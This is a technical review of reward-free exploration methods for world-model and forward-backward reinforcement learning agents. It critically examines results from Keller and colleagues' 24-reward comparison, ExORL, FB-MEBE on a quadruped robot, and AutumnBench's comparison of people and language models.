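Most experiments so far compared a new exploration method with a few older ones, and each team used its own world model and training settings. SENSEI did better than Plan2Explore on a simulated desk, and CIG did better than plain disagreement in puzzles, but we can't tell from these results whether SENSEI or CIG would do better in the same environment. Keller and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing 24 exploration rewards on the same agent.

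### One agent, 24 rewards

The agent trains its exploration policy inside its world model, as Plan2Explore does, but any of the 24 rewards can replace ensemble disagreement. Nine are curiosity rewards, including prediction error, learning progress and information gain. Four are entropy rewards, given for visiting rare states. The other 11 are competency rewards, which cover empowerment and skill discovery. Since none of the rewards trains the world model directly, any difference between the resulting models must come from the data the agents collected or from chance.

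Keller and colleagues combined the rewards with three ways of training the model. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct the current observation from its latent state. NE-Dreamer predicts the features of the next observation, and R2-Dreamer matches its latent state to the features of the current one. Without reconstruction, these two models can ignore visual detail, but they could also match their targets by giving every observation the same features. Both therefore use a loss that pushes each predicted feature to correlate with its own target and not with the others. The three models differ in other parts too, so the study cannot isolate the effect of reconstruction.

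The 24 rewards are also not exact copies of the published methods. The version of APT, a nearest-neighbour method, trains its features differently from the original. One of the empowerment rewards skips finding the best distribution of actions, which is part of the definition of empowerment. After exploring, the agent cannot use the skills it has discovered, although reusing them is a main purpose of skill discovery. A low score for a competency reward is therefore evidence about the data the agent collects with it, but only weak evidence of what the full method could do.

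### How many tasks share a model

The tests cover four kinds of environment.

| Environment | Exploration steps | Tasks that share an environment | Practice steps in the adaptation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control suite, 25 tasks | 1 million | Probably 1 to 4 | Walker only |
| Two-legged walker | 1 million | 3 | 200,000 |
| Robot kitchen | 1 million | 6 | Not tested |
| Craftax Classic | 5 million | 1 | 500,000 |

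The first row is an inference, because Keller and colleagues do not list their 25 tasks. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a fast reimplementation of the DeepMind Control Suite, reports results on 25 tasks with 13 bodies. Four of the tasks use a cart that balances a pole, while many of the other bodies have one task each. If these are the same 25 tasks, the control results come mostly from models that were each used for one or two tasks.

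Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) introduced Craftax Classic in *Craftax* as a fast rewrite of Crafter, a simplified Minecraft game. The player has 17 actions and earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in an episode, such as drinking water or making a stone pickaxe. It also gains 0.1 points for each health point it recovers and loses 0.1 for each one it loses. The game generates a new world for every episode, so the agent has to learn the rules and cannot memorise a map. However, there is only one reward function, which both the zero-shot and adaptation tests use.

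In the zero-shot tests, the agent receives the task's rewards while it explores. These rewards train a separate reward predictor and task policy, but no training signal from either reaches the world model or the exploration policy. Exploration is therefore task-agnostic, although the researchers chose the task before it began. Choosing the task in advance could matter in Craftax, because the agent's memory holds only the latest 500,000 steps. The predictor in the test learned from rewards throughout exploration. If the researchers had instead chosen the task after 5 million steps, 90% of the data would have been gone, and a new predictor could have learned only from the rest.

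The adaptation test is closer to the setting where the task is named only after exploration. Keller and colleagues discard the task policy, its value estimates and the reward predictor, but keep the world model and the stored data. They train new components for 5,000 updates with the world model fixed. The agent then practises the task while all the components, including the world model, train together.

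### Control tasks and Craftax

On the control tasks, where the agent received body readings instead of images, many of the exploration rewards led to zero-shot scores as high as those of an agent trained on the task itself. Disagreement, CIG and Never Give Up (NGU) were among the best. All of these agents used DreamerV3.

The summary score is an interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results before averaging, so an explorer could fail completely at six of the 25 tasks and still score 100%. This method is reasonable for comparing algorithms because it keeps one outlier from dominating the score. But the lowest-scoring tasks matter most for a model meant to serve any goal.

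The walker is a better test of reuse. The agent explores in the Stand environment, and separate policies then learn to stand, walk and run inside the same model. Keller and colleagues compared these policies with ones learned from the data of an agent trained only to stand. Curiosity gave the best transfer overall. When the agent saw images instead of body readings, curiosity and entropy rewards still worked well, especially with DreamerV3, but competency rewards did much worse. With body readings, R2-Dreamer also supported strong transfer.

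The kitchen has the most tasks, with six. A robot arm explored for 1 million steps in a scene where the agent trained with a reward was learning to move a kettle. The main results cover the kettle, a light switch and a sliding cabinet. On the other three tasks, random network distillation (RND) always succeeded with the microwave, only Proto-RL ever succeeded with the bottom burner (20% of the time), and none of the 24 rewards led to success with the hinged cabinet. So no explorer produced a model good enough for all six tasks, even though they took place in one small, fixed workspace. Keller and colleagues warn that the kitchen results do not establish full coverage of the tasks.

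In Craftax, the best explorer reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score after five times as many steps as in the control tests. Its reward was prediction error, the simplest kind of curiosity. Many of the entropy and competency rewards that had beaten random actions on the control tasks gave no benefit here. The agents in Craftax saw images, but Keller and colleagues doubt that this explains the gap, because the walker could learn well from images, and they point to the structure of the game.

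*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) describes that structure. To collect a diamond, the player needs an iron pickaxe, which it makes from wood, coal and iron near a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, which the player can collect only with a wooden pickaxe. An explorer that never makes a wooden pickaxe will have no data about stone, furnaces or diamonds. A walker can find out what a faster step does without first making a chain of tools like this.

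In Hafner's paper introducing Crafter, Plan2Explore earned 2.1 points per episode while exploring, the same as random actions, and RND earned 0.7. These scores were incidental to exploration, whereas the 51% comes from a policy trained for the reward, so they are not directly comparable. They suggest that an explorer might come across little of the game in its first million steps.

### Is curiosity really the best family?

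Keller and colleagues ranked all 24 rewards in six settings, then compared the families using each family's four rewards with the best average rank and the type of world model that suited the family best. On a scale from 0 (always last) to 100 (always first), curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competency 53.

This procedure favours large families. Curiosity's score comes from the best four of its nine members, while entropy's comes from all four of its members. By a rough calculation, if the families did not really differ, curiosity would still score between 60 and 77, depending on how consistent the rankings were across settings, and entropy would score 50. Competency's weakness looks real, because it came last even though its best four were chosen from 11, but curiosity's lead over entropy is less certain.

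The comparison between families also depends on how the study labels its objectives. It classes RND and NGU as curiosity, but both reward novelty. NGU measures novelty by multiplying a state's distance from other states in the same episode by the RND reward, which covers the agent's whole lifetime. Moving RND and NGU into the entropy family would strengthen that family considerably.

Keller and colleagues also grouped simple rewards with related but more elaborate ones. The table shows how much exploring first improved performance after practice, in percentage points of the task-trained agent's score. Each figure is an average over the walker with body readings, the walker with images, and Craftax, using all three world models in each.

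| Simple reward | Gain | More elaborate relatives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 17.7 | ICM; C-TeC | 12.8; 0.8 |
| Disagreement | 19.8 | MAX; CIG | 18.0; 10.7 |
| RND | 20.1 | NGU | 23.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance (APT variant) | −1.7 | Proto-RL | 25.8 |

ICM, a method from Pathak and colleagues, predicts only features related to the agent's actions. Predicting the world model's own latent state worked better in this study, perhaps because the world model has already compressed the image and a second layer of learned features has little left to add. C-TeC, which takes more distant future states into account, hardly helped. But the two largest gains in the table came from elaborate methods, and the largest came from Proto-RL, an entropy reward that groups similar states around prototypes. The evidence for keeping rewards simple is therefore limited to prediction error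 and disagreement.

### After 500,000 steps of practice

In Craftax, an agent that had explored with NGU and DreamerV3 scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of adaptation, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch, or about 16 achievements per episode instead of 6. Hafner's human experts averaged 14.3.

Some of this gain may come from stored data, since the pretrained agent keeps both its memory and its model, while the other agent starts with neither. The score is also the best of 72 combinations of reward and world model, so it probably reflects some luck, but luck alone is very unlikely to explain a ten-point difference.

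Keller and colleagues suggest that NGU did well because Craftax requires memory, and NGU tracks novelty over two different timescales. Their implementation makes this explanation doubtful. The exploration policy trains on imagined sequences of 15 steps, while an episode can last 10,000, and NGU compares each imagined state only with earlier ones in the same sequence. NGU may have helped simply by discouraging the agent from going back and forth between the same few states, which would not require much memory.

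The number of points also doesn't show which achievements the agent can perform. Crafter's second measure, the score, is a geometric mean of the success rates and puts much more weight on rare achievements (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*). Raising the success rate of one achievement from 0% to 1% improves the score as much as raising another from 49% to 99%, although the second change adds 50 times as many points.

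*Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent that learned from scratch earned 72.5% of the maximum points, against 65% for human experts, but its score was 35.6%, against their 50.5%. An agent can therefore earn more points than people while rarely managing the hardest achievements. Those rare achievements are the better test of a model that should serve any goal, because a later task might be to collect a diamond. The headline figure of 15.8 does not show whether NGU's model was good enough for that.

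### More training in imagination, worse adaptation

Keller and colleagues also varied how much the task policy trained in imagination before the agent began to practise. They averaged the results over seven of the best exploration rewards. For the walker with images, more training improved both the zero-shot score and the score after practice. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the zero-shot score but made the score after practice worse. Going to 500,000 updates did not improve the zero-shot score further and made the score after practice much worse.

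All three agents began practising with the same kind of world model, so the harm must come from the task components. Keller and colleagues argue that the model may be accurate about familiar situations but poor at predicting the transitions needed for further progress. Longer training makes the policy better at exploiting what the model already predicts well, and less likely to try anything else. Suppose the model has learned a lot about gathering wood but very little about iron. After long training, the agent will be excellent at gathering wood and will keep doing it when practice starts, so it will collect hardly any data about iron. A less trained policy makes more varied mistakes, some of which may be informative.

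The policies differ in more than their number of updates. Those with 5,000 and 50,000 updates were new and trained inside a frozen model, but the one with 500,000 updates was trained during the exploration phase, when the model was still changing. Only the comparison between 5,000 and 50,000 updates shows the effect of training longer in a frozen model.

Other work on the same game supports the view that training a policy in a poor model harms it. Dedieu and colleagues built an agent that waits until its model has been trained on enough data before using it to train the policy. Without the wait, the agent's reward fell from 67.4% of the maximum to 33.5%. Kim and colleagues show trees disappearing and multiplying in sequences generated by DreamerV3. Even their improved model predicts every part of the next frame correctly only 51% of the time, partly because creatures move at random.

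Errors like these usually do less harm once an agent can act. Chen and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the finished world model of a successful agent, without interaction. The new policies still did worse on several tasks, so a model that was good enough for one policy was not good enough for another. Letting agents that were learning from stored data collect an extra 10% themselves generally restored performance. These tasks were control, manipulation and simple arcade games. In Craftax, half a million steps of practice did not undo the damage, perhaps because an agent that repeats what it knows can collect a lot of data without seeing anything new.

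Someone who has explored an environment like Craftax and wants to adapt the model to a task should probably not start from the policy with the best zero-shot score.

### When does exploration pay for itself?

Keller and colleagues found that the agent that started from scratch needed about 3.11 million steps to reach 15.8 points, while the pretrained agent needed 500,000 steps of practice. They describe this as a 6.22-fold improvement in efficiency. An appendix states that this figure excludes the exploration steps, the updates in the frozen model, and the computing time.

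The exploration took 5 million steps. For a single task, exploring first therefore costs 5.5 million steps in total, 77% more than starting from scratch. Each task after exploration saves 3.11 − 0.5 = 2.61 million steps, so the number of tasks needed to recover the cost is

5 / 2.61 ≈ 1.9.

Over two tasks, exploring first would take slightly fewer steps than training from scratch each time, 6 million against 6.22 million. If training from scratch took less than 3 million steps per task, exploration would not save steps until the third task. That is possible, because the score of 15.8 comes from an agent that always takes its preferred action, while the learning curve it is compared with comes from one that picks its actions partly at random. If the randomness lowers the score, the estimate of 3.11 million steps from scratch is too high.

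The answer also depends on which agent is trained from scratch. Kim and colleagues' agent earned 63.1% of the maximum after 500,000 steps, or about 13.9 points, and 72.5% after 1 million, or about 15.9. It therefore reaches the pretrained agent's level in roughly 1 million steps with no exploration phase. Compared with this agent, exploration saves only about 500,000 steps per task, so it takes ten tasks to save as many steps as the exploration phase used. The table gives the totals in millions of steps.

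| Tasks | Explore once, then practise | DreamerV3 from scratch each time | Kim and colleagues' agent from scratch each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 31.1 | 10 |

The last column compares results from two studies, and the comparison is a little unfair to exploration. Kim and colleagues' agent has a better world model for this game. If it explored first, it might also need less practice, and it might need less exploration than Keller and colleagues' agent. Keller and colleagues report no adaptation results after shorter exploration in Craftax, so 5 million steps may be more than their agent needed.

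All of these totals are calculated as if exploration would save as many steps on every later task as it did on the one tested. Craftax has only one reward function, so nobody has checked this. Exploration would save very few steps on a task such as collecting wood, which is easy to learn from scratch. It might save many on a task that depends on iron if the explorer had found some, but otherwise it would save none.

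Total steps are also not always the right measure. Matthews and colleagues ran 1 billion steps of Craftax Classic in under an hour on a single GPU, and a standard learning method with no world model reached 90% of the maximum reward. Saving 2.6 million steps matters very little in a game that runs this fast, but it could save months of work with a physical robot. If the robot would otherwise be idle until it was given a task, its owner might gladly use 5 million steps for exploration to cut the wait after that from 3.11 million steps to 500,000, even for a single task.

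## Exploration datasets reused by learners that did not collect them

Keller and colleagues' pretrained agent began its practice in Craftax with both its world model and its stored experience, so either could explain its advantage. Two older benchmarks test these separately, with the Unsupervised RL Benchmark carrying over only the trained networks from exploration to the task and ExORL carrying over only the data. If the data are enough on their own, one team could explore an environment once and publish the recordings for other people's learners.

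### Carrying over the networks

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) introduced the Unsupervised RL Benchmark (*URLB*), which has three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. An agent explores with one of them for up to 2 million steps, using one of eight intrinsic rewards. It then practises each of four tasks for 100,000 steps, starting with its trained policy and value networks but an empty memory. To solve the benchmark, the agent would have to match one trained on the task itself for 2 million steps.

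The best methods reached 40% to 70% of that agent's score. When agents received positions and velocities instead of images, starting from untrained networks worked about as well as most kinds of exploration. In nine of 18 experiments, exploring for longer did not improve the score after practice or made it worse. This may be because an explorer keeps moving on to whatever is new, which leaves its final networks good mainly at the behaviour it pursued last.

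*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) later reported near-optimal scores from images with a method that learns a world model. It notes that the environment is almost identical in the two phases, which makes the benchmark easier for such methods.

### Carrying over the data

*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) introduced ExORL, a framework that reuses an explorer's data without the explorer. The explorer first collects transitions, usually a million, without a reward. Once there is a task, a program computes the reward for every stored transition. A new learner then trains on the labelled data and cannot act in the environment until the test. Plan2Explore had already relabelled data this way, but ExORL evaluates the dataset itself. Yarats and colleagues combined nine explorers (the eight from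 the earlier benchmark, plus random actions) with five learners.

A learner that cannot act may overvalue actions missing from its data. Algorithms designed for fixed datasets guard against this, for example by staying close to the recorded actions. TD3, a standard method for agents that can keep acting, has no such safeguard, but Yarats and colleagues found that on exploratory data it usually beat the three specialised algorithms they tested. They suggest that varied data leave the learner less to guess and let it combine parts of different episodes into a better route.

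The ranking was different for data from an agent that had been learning the same task. TD3+BC, which is TD3 with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions, performed best on that data. The results support the claim in the study's title, but they also show that the best algorithm depends on which agent collected the data.

The advantage of exploratory data was clearest on new tasks. Yarats and colleagues compared TD3 trained on the complete record of an agent learning to make the walker stand with TD3 trained on data from the entropy-based explorer Proto-RL. Over four tasks (standing, walking, running and flipping), TD3 scored 106% higher on average with the exploratory data. When a quarter of the dataset was exploratory and the rest came from the original task, TD3 did nearly as well on new tasks as with exploratory data alone.

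No explorer collected the best data in every case. With the robot arm, random actions beat all eight intrinsic rewards, because the other explorers took the arm outside its workspace, where it could earn little reward. For the walker, a skill-discovery method did best with little data, and a prediction-error method did best with a lot. It was important to keep the prediction-error method's early data as well as its late data. A benchmark that kept only the final policy's behaviour would omit the early data.

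### A summary of where policies lead

ExORL still needs 500,000 training updates for every new reward. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduces forward-backward representations (FB), a method that does this training before the reward is known.

FB starts from the successor measure, which counts how often a policy π will visit each state and action, with later visits counting for less:

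M^π(s, a, s′, a′) = Σ γ^t · Pr(s_t = s′, a_t = a′ | s, a, π).

The sum runs over future steps t, and γ is the discount factor. The value of taking action a in state s and then following π is the sum of M^π(s, a, s′, a′) · r(s′, a′) over all s′ and a′. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot's policy will make 3 discounted visits to the kitchen and 7 to the workshop. If each kitchen visit has a reward of 1 and workshop visits have none, the policy is worth 3. If each workshop visit instead has a reward of −0.2, the policy is worth 1.6. Evaluating the policy on this second task requires no further learning.

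This evaluates one policy but does not find the best one. FB therefore learns about a whole family of policies π_z, where z is a list of d numbers. It trains two networks, F and B, so that

In each state s, the policy π_z chooses the action a that maximises F(s, a, z) · z, and M^{π_z}(s, a, s′, a′) ≈ [ F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) ] ρ(s′, a′).

Here ρ is how often each state and action appears in the data. Roughly, F describes where the agent will go from a state, and B describes how it can get to one. For a new reward r, the agent calculates

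z_r = average over the data of r(s, a) B(s, a)

and follows the policy π_z with z = z_r.

Substituting the first formula into the calculation of value gives F(s, a, z) · z_r as the value of policy π_z for reward r. When z equals z_r, the policy already maximises this value in every state. A policy that always chooses the action with the highest value under its own value function is optimal, so if the networks are exact, the agent has the best policy without any planning.

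Touati and Ollivier tested FB in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman. With a large enough d, FB reached goals about as reliably as methods trained specifically to reach goals. It could also head for a goal while avoiding places that became forbidden only after training, by setting z to B(goal) minus a multiple of B(s) for each forbidden place s.

FB predicts long-run visits directly, whereas a world model predicts one step at a time. FB therefore cannot generate an imagined sequence of states, but it avoids the errors that build up in one. In a finite environment, an exact successor measure would still contain a world model. Its matrix form is M = (I − γP_π)^(−1), so the transition probabilities under π are P_π = (I − M^(−1))/γ. With a small d, F and B give only a compressed version of M, which may lose the individual transitions.

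FB can learn from data it did not collect. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) trained it on several ExORL datasets to separate the learner's contribution from the explorer's. With a good dataset, FB reached 85% of the score that TD3 achieved when trained on the same data with the task's reward.

### Rewards that FB cannot serve

The dimension d is the main limit. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. An environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions would need a d of at least 10,000, while experiments often use 50 or 100. With a smaller d, the guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of B's outputs. If a reward is uncorrelated with B, z_r is zero and the agent treats the task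 as having no reward.

Touati and Ollivier expected FB to lose fine spatial detail first. In one maze, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal. They suggest training B only on features that will matter, such as position. FB can then handle any reward that depends only on those features if d is large enough, but this requires knowing the features in advance.

The formula for z_r also requires rewards for the stored data. If the agent can discover the reward only by acting, it has to explore again. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) uses the trained model's own policies for this second exploration and balances learning about the reward against earning it.

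FB is also difficult to train because F and the policies depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues found that FB had not converged after 100,000 updates even in an environment with three states. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the successor measure only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once. It converged in the same environment, but a single improvement may not reach the best policy.

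They also compared methods on ExORL data. For four of the seven learners, the table shows zero-shot scores averaged over four tasks for each body. ICVF and HILP learn how far the agent is from a goal.

| Learner | Walker | Cheetah | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICVF | 619 | 187 | 546 |
| HILP | 393 | 116 | 352 |
| FB | 400 | 271 | 246 |
| One-step FB | 379 | 378 | 645 |

The algorithm also matters. On the four-legged robot, one-step FB scored more than twice as high as FB with the same recordings, but on the walker, ICVF did much better than either.

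### Exploring where the learner is uncertain

Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) argue in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* that FB should be used to help choose the data it learns from. An ordinary exploration method may collect data that makes no difference to the policies FB is meant to learn.

Their agent trains five F networks and measures how much their estimates of the value F(s, a, z) · z differ. All five share one B, because two separately trained FB pairs can describe the same policies in rotated coordinates, which would make their F networks differ even when the policies don't. The agent samples many z vectors at random, picks the one whose value is most uncertain in the current state, and follows that policy for 100 steps before choosing again. It needs no reward because each z represents a possible task.

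Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested the method on 15 tasks in five simulated environments. It learned faster in every environment than FB agents that picked policies by choosing z at random, and it ended with similar or better scores. The gain was smallest in the cheetah environment. Choosing actions at random did much worse than choosing policies at random. The researchers show the faster learning as curves and give no overall speedup factor.

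The experiment is weaker evidence against separate explorers. The comparison with random network distillation used a finished dataset, and the curves show only the best score FB reached with it, not how many steps that explorer would have needed to do as well. B also received as input only a few chosen features, such as the walker's speed and the height and tilt of its torso, so the agent's uncertainty already concerned the kinds of task in the test.

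### A four-legged robot that stopped finding new behaviour

Choosing z at random can fail badly. Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained FB on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, using only data that its own policies collected. The variety of its behaviour stopped growing, and its data contained few fast movements. Its zero-shot performance deteriorated, and the simulated robot dragged its feet too much for the policies to be usable on a real one. Any learner that collects its own data faces this risk, since policies trained on a narrow range of behaviour tend to produce similarly narrow data.

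Adding a penalty for sliding feet and jerky movements stopped the dragging but made exploration even narrower. Hu and colleagues suspect exploration narrowed because standing still avoids the penalty.

Their remedy, FB-MEBE, keeps the penalty and sends the robot towards rarely visited states. A separate network estimates the density q(s) of past visits around each state. The agent draws a goal s from its stored data with a weight of roughly 1/q(s)² and sets z = B(s). A state in a region a tenth as dense gets about 100 times the weight. The agent picks 80% of its exploration policies this way and the rest at random.

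In simulation, FB-MEBE had the most varied behaviour and the best average score on 17 tasks that required different speeds, with its largest advantage at high speeds. On tasks that required the robot to tilt its body, it matched the best alternative, which chose goals from past data without favouring rare ones. FB-MEBE did better at large angles but worse at small ones, perhaps because the robot spent less time near its normal posture.

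Hu and colleagues also separated the effects of data and training. FB-MEBE normally favours rare goals both when it collects data and when it trains its networks. A version that favoured them only during data collection did about as well on the speed tasks, which suggests that most of the gain on those tasks came from the data.

Hu and colleagues then ran the policies on a real Go2 robot without further training. An operator could set the robot's speed, tilt and height with a joystick, and the robot could walk forwards with its body pitched at 15 degrees. This test was a demonstration and did not compare exploration methods. *BFM-Zero* (2025), an earlier system for humanoid robots, combined simulated experience with motion-capture recordings, whereas Hu and colleagues needed no outside recordings.

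The exploration depended on the task type. For the speed tasks, the agent looked for rare horizontal velocities and ignored goals where the robot was tilted by more than 21.5 degrees. For the tilt tasks, it looked for rare orientations. B took only the body's velocity, rotation, tilt and height as input, so FB had no direct way to represent a reward for raising one paw.

### Independent of the goal but not of the learner

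A goal-independent dataset can still suit one learner better than another. In finite environments, Jin and colleagues' coverage condition is enough for any accurate planner that uses the estimated transition probabilities. With neural networks, two learners can learn different things from the same data, so they may need different additional data.

The learner can affect both what the agent tries to visit and whether it can get there. Armengol Urpí and colleagues' method uses the learner's uncertainty to choose what to visit. FB-MEBE chooses targets by visit density, which a different learner could also use, but it relies on FB's policies to reach them. If those policies cannot yet make the robot run, the agent will have trouble collecting data about running. Neither study trained another kind of learner on its data, so we don't know whether data collected for FB are worse for other learners.

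A good argument for collecting broad data anyway is that it may outlast the learner. Zheng and colleagues used ExORL recordings in 2026, four years after their release, to test methods that did not exist when the explorers ran. An explorer that targeted FB's uncertainty in 2022 would have collected data chosen for a learner that researchers have since changed. One-step FB, for example, estimates different values because its F describes only the policy that collected the data.

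Adapting the learner may also take fewer resources than collecting more data from the environment. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that FB overestimates the value of actions missing from its data, especially when the dataset is small or of low quality. In one test, Jeen removed every leftward move from a maze dataset. FB then failed to reach either of two goals, while a version that lowered its value estimates for missing actions reached both using the same data.

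Reusing a dataset works only if it contains enough information to build a solution. A dataset owner who can return to the environment could collect broad data first, use the current learner's uncertainty to choose some of the rest, and keep all of it for later learners.

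## AutumnBench, where people and language models explore before the test

Researchers can train a new learner on old ExORL recordings, but they test it in the same environment that the explorer recorded. WorldTest, a test format that Warrier and colleagues proposed in October 2025 and revised in 2026, allows the environment to change between exploration and the test. The score depends only on what the agent does, so people, language models and conventional learners can all take it.

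Before exploring, the agent learns which type of test it will face but none of the details. It then explores without a reward for as long as it chooses, and can reset the environment to its starting state at any time. When the agent asks for the test, the program supplies the details, such as a goal or a changed rule, and scores the agent's performance.

### Forty-three small worlds

AutumnBench applies this format to 43 grid worlds, most of them 16 × 16 cells. Each world is a short program that describes how coloured objects behave. Some resemble old video games or board games such as Nim, while others imitate plant growth or building sandcastles. In 25 of the worlds, objects visibly move even if the agent does nothing. Each world has one problem of each type, for 129 problems in total.

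| Test | What the agent must do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-frame prediction | Watch a recording in which a mask covers part of the grid, then choose what is behind the mask at the end from six options | 1 or 0 |
| Planning | Make part of the grid match a target pattern, without resets | 1 or 0 |
| Change detection | Act in a world where one rule changes at some point, then say when it changed | 1 for the right step or the one before, 0 for anything earlier, and part of a point for a late answer |

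Change detection is the only task that alters a rule. The planning task uses the world the agent has explored, so it is much like the zero-shot tests in earlier sections.

### A blue cell that moves by itself

The world labelled 6JVMF starts as a black grid with one blue cell near the middle. Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 language model from Anthropic, explored it before a hidden-frame test and kept notes. It pressed the right arrow, and the cell moved left. After a few more presses, it concluded in its notes that the left arrow moved the cell right and the other three arrows moved it left. When the cell began moving back and forth at the edge of the grid whichever arrow the model pressed, the model attributed this to the boundary. Clicking seemed to do nothing.

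The notes from this phase list the no-op, which lets one step pass, as an available action, but they don't record the model ever trying it. The test recording began with nine no-ops, and the cell moved after every one, so at least some of the "controls" were probably coincidences. The model had also concluded that clicks had no effect, but after several clicks behind the mask, more blue cells came out from the mask's edges. The model chose its answer partly by matching blue cells to the places clicked, even though it had just watched such cells wander around the grid.

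An explorer needs a no-op, as an experiment needs a control condition, to separate the effects of its actions from what would have happened anyway. Jin and colleagues' explorer would have tried the no-op, because their coverage condition applies to every available action.

### People, models and a random agent

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and collected 20 human attempts at each problem. They gave five language models one attempt each, and later added Claude Opus 4.6 to see whether a newer model would do much better. People scored 90.2% overall and did better than the five original models on every type of test. The table shows the models' scores in percent.

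| Agent | Hidden frame | Planning | Change detection | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2 | 55.8 | 19.8 | 39.9 |
| o3 | 27.9 | 32.6 | 22.2 | 27.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 34.9 | 9.5 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 14.0 | 20.3 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6 | 20.9 | 11.6 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5 | 20.9 | 7.7 | 15.7 |
| Random agent | 16.7 | 39.9 | at least 16 | at least 24 |

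The other scores are low compared with the random baselines in the last row. Guessing among six options is right 16.7% of the time. In the planning test, an agent that acted at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the goal 39.9% of the time on average, more often than any of the five original models.

The paper gives no random score for change detection, but its scoring formula implies one. If the rule changes at step t* and the agent names a later step t, it scores

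1.377 / (1 − x e^(−x)) − 1.178, where x = t / t*.

An answer twice as late as the right one scores 0.71, and an extremely late answer still scores about 0.2. Random actions trigger the change within 1,000 steps in 80% of cases on average, so an agent that acted randomly and then named the last step would score at least 16% without learning anything, which would beat three of the five original models overall.

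A low planning score on AutumnBench is weak evidence about the quality of a world model when random actions do better, so the models may still have learned something. A model could quit the planning test when it got stuck, and one that stopped after 50 careful moves could easily lose to an agent that made 1,000 random ones. There were also only 43 problems of each type, with one attempt at each, so a single extra success adds 2.3 points.

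### What "human" means

The human score of 90.2% is based on the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts at each problem, not the average. Warrier and colleagues chose this percentile to represent someone who takes the task seriously, since some online participants make little effort.

On a problem scored 1 or 0, this rule gives people full marks even if only five of the 20 succeed. A hypothetical model with a 30% chance of solving each problem would score about 30% with one attempt per problem, as in this study. With 20 attempts and the percentile rule used for people, it would get full marks on about three quarters of the problems. The difference between people's 90% and the best model's 40% therefore overstates how far that model was behind a typical participant, though the published averages don't show by how much.

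Some of the gap is still hard to explain away, because every model, including Opus 4.6, scored zero on all three tests in 12 of the 43 worlds.

Warrier and colleagues also tested an agent with a perfect world model, which could run the true program of each world. It did significantly worse than people on all three types of test. In planning, it could search only to a depth of 10, so it could miss a distant goal. In the other two tests, it had to match its simulations to what it saw, which is difficult when the world involves chance. AutumnBench therefore tests how well an agent uses a model as well as how well it learns one.

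Models' scores rose with the computing cost per problem in 25 of the 43 AutumnBench worlds and stayed flat or fell in the other 18. Those 18 tended to be either so easy that a few random actions solved them or so hard that every model struggled. The comparison is between cheaper and more expensive models, so it doesn't show what would happen if the same model had more time. In a test on eight worlds, changing the instructions made little difference to scores, usually less than 10 points.

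### How people and models explored

People reset the world more often than the models did. Warrier and colleagues report that resets made up 12.5% of people's actions and no-ops another 12.5%, while the two together made up less than 7% of the models' actions. The first version of the paper contradicts this by also giving a combined figure of 11.5% for o3, but even that is well below people's 25%.

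These percentages count each *distinct* action once, so they don't show how much time people spend on each action. Someone who presses all four arrows, clicks on two cells, waits and resets has used eight distinct actions. Resetting is one of the eight, or 12.5%, whether the person does it once or 50 times.

The no-op figures also depend on the interface. For people, the grid advanced between three and eight times a second, and the program recorded a no-op whenever they didn't act before the next step, even if they had only paused to think. For the models, the grid advanced only after they submitted an action, so they had to select a no-op to wait.

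A more informative measure compares the actions just before a reset with those just after it, since an explorer testing a hypothesis might repeat the same sequence with one change. The overlap, measured by the longest sequence of actions that appears in the same order before and after the reset, averaged 64% for people and between 19% and 36% for the models. The higher overlap for people may reflect deliberate experimentation, but the comparison includes no-ops, so two stretches in which a person mostly watched would also look alike.

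People also tried a wider range of clicks in about two thirds of the worlds. In one game, they clicked on about 76 different cells on average, while individual models averaged between 7 and 23. By the end of exploration, people's actions had become more repetitive than the models', which Warrier and colleagues interpret as a sign that people had learned which actions were worth testing.

### Does exploration explain the gap?

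In the 2026 version, Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap between people and language models partly to differences in exploration. Earlier, they had only conjectured that resets played a role, describing a "possible link" between resetting and better models. People explored differently and scored higher, but the study does not establish how much of their higher scores came from the way they explored.

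The best evidence that exploration matters is how many of the rules in each world's program people and models triggered while exploring. People triggered 92.5% of the rules at least once, and the five models triggered between 69% and 83%. Each model also tended to score higher in worlds where it had triggered more of the rules, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40. But differences in difficulty between worlds could also explain these correlations, since simpler worlds have rules that are easier to trigger and tests that are easier to pass.

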